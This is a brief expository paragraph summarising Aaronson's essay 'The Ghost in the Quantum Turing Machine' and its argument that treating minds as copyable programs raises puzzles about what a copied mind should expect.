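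In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson argues more broadly that treating the mind as just a program, which many people hope will avoid philosophical puzzles, creates more of them because programs can be copied. A program that knows it is one of several exact copies needs a way to decide what it should expect to happen next. Aaronson calls the answer that it will expect whatever its code makes it expect a worthless tautology, since this gives the program no guidance. He thinks humans can escape these puzzles only if some physical obstacle prevents anyone from copying a mind perfectly, but he adds that the puzzles are no evidence that such an obstacle exists.
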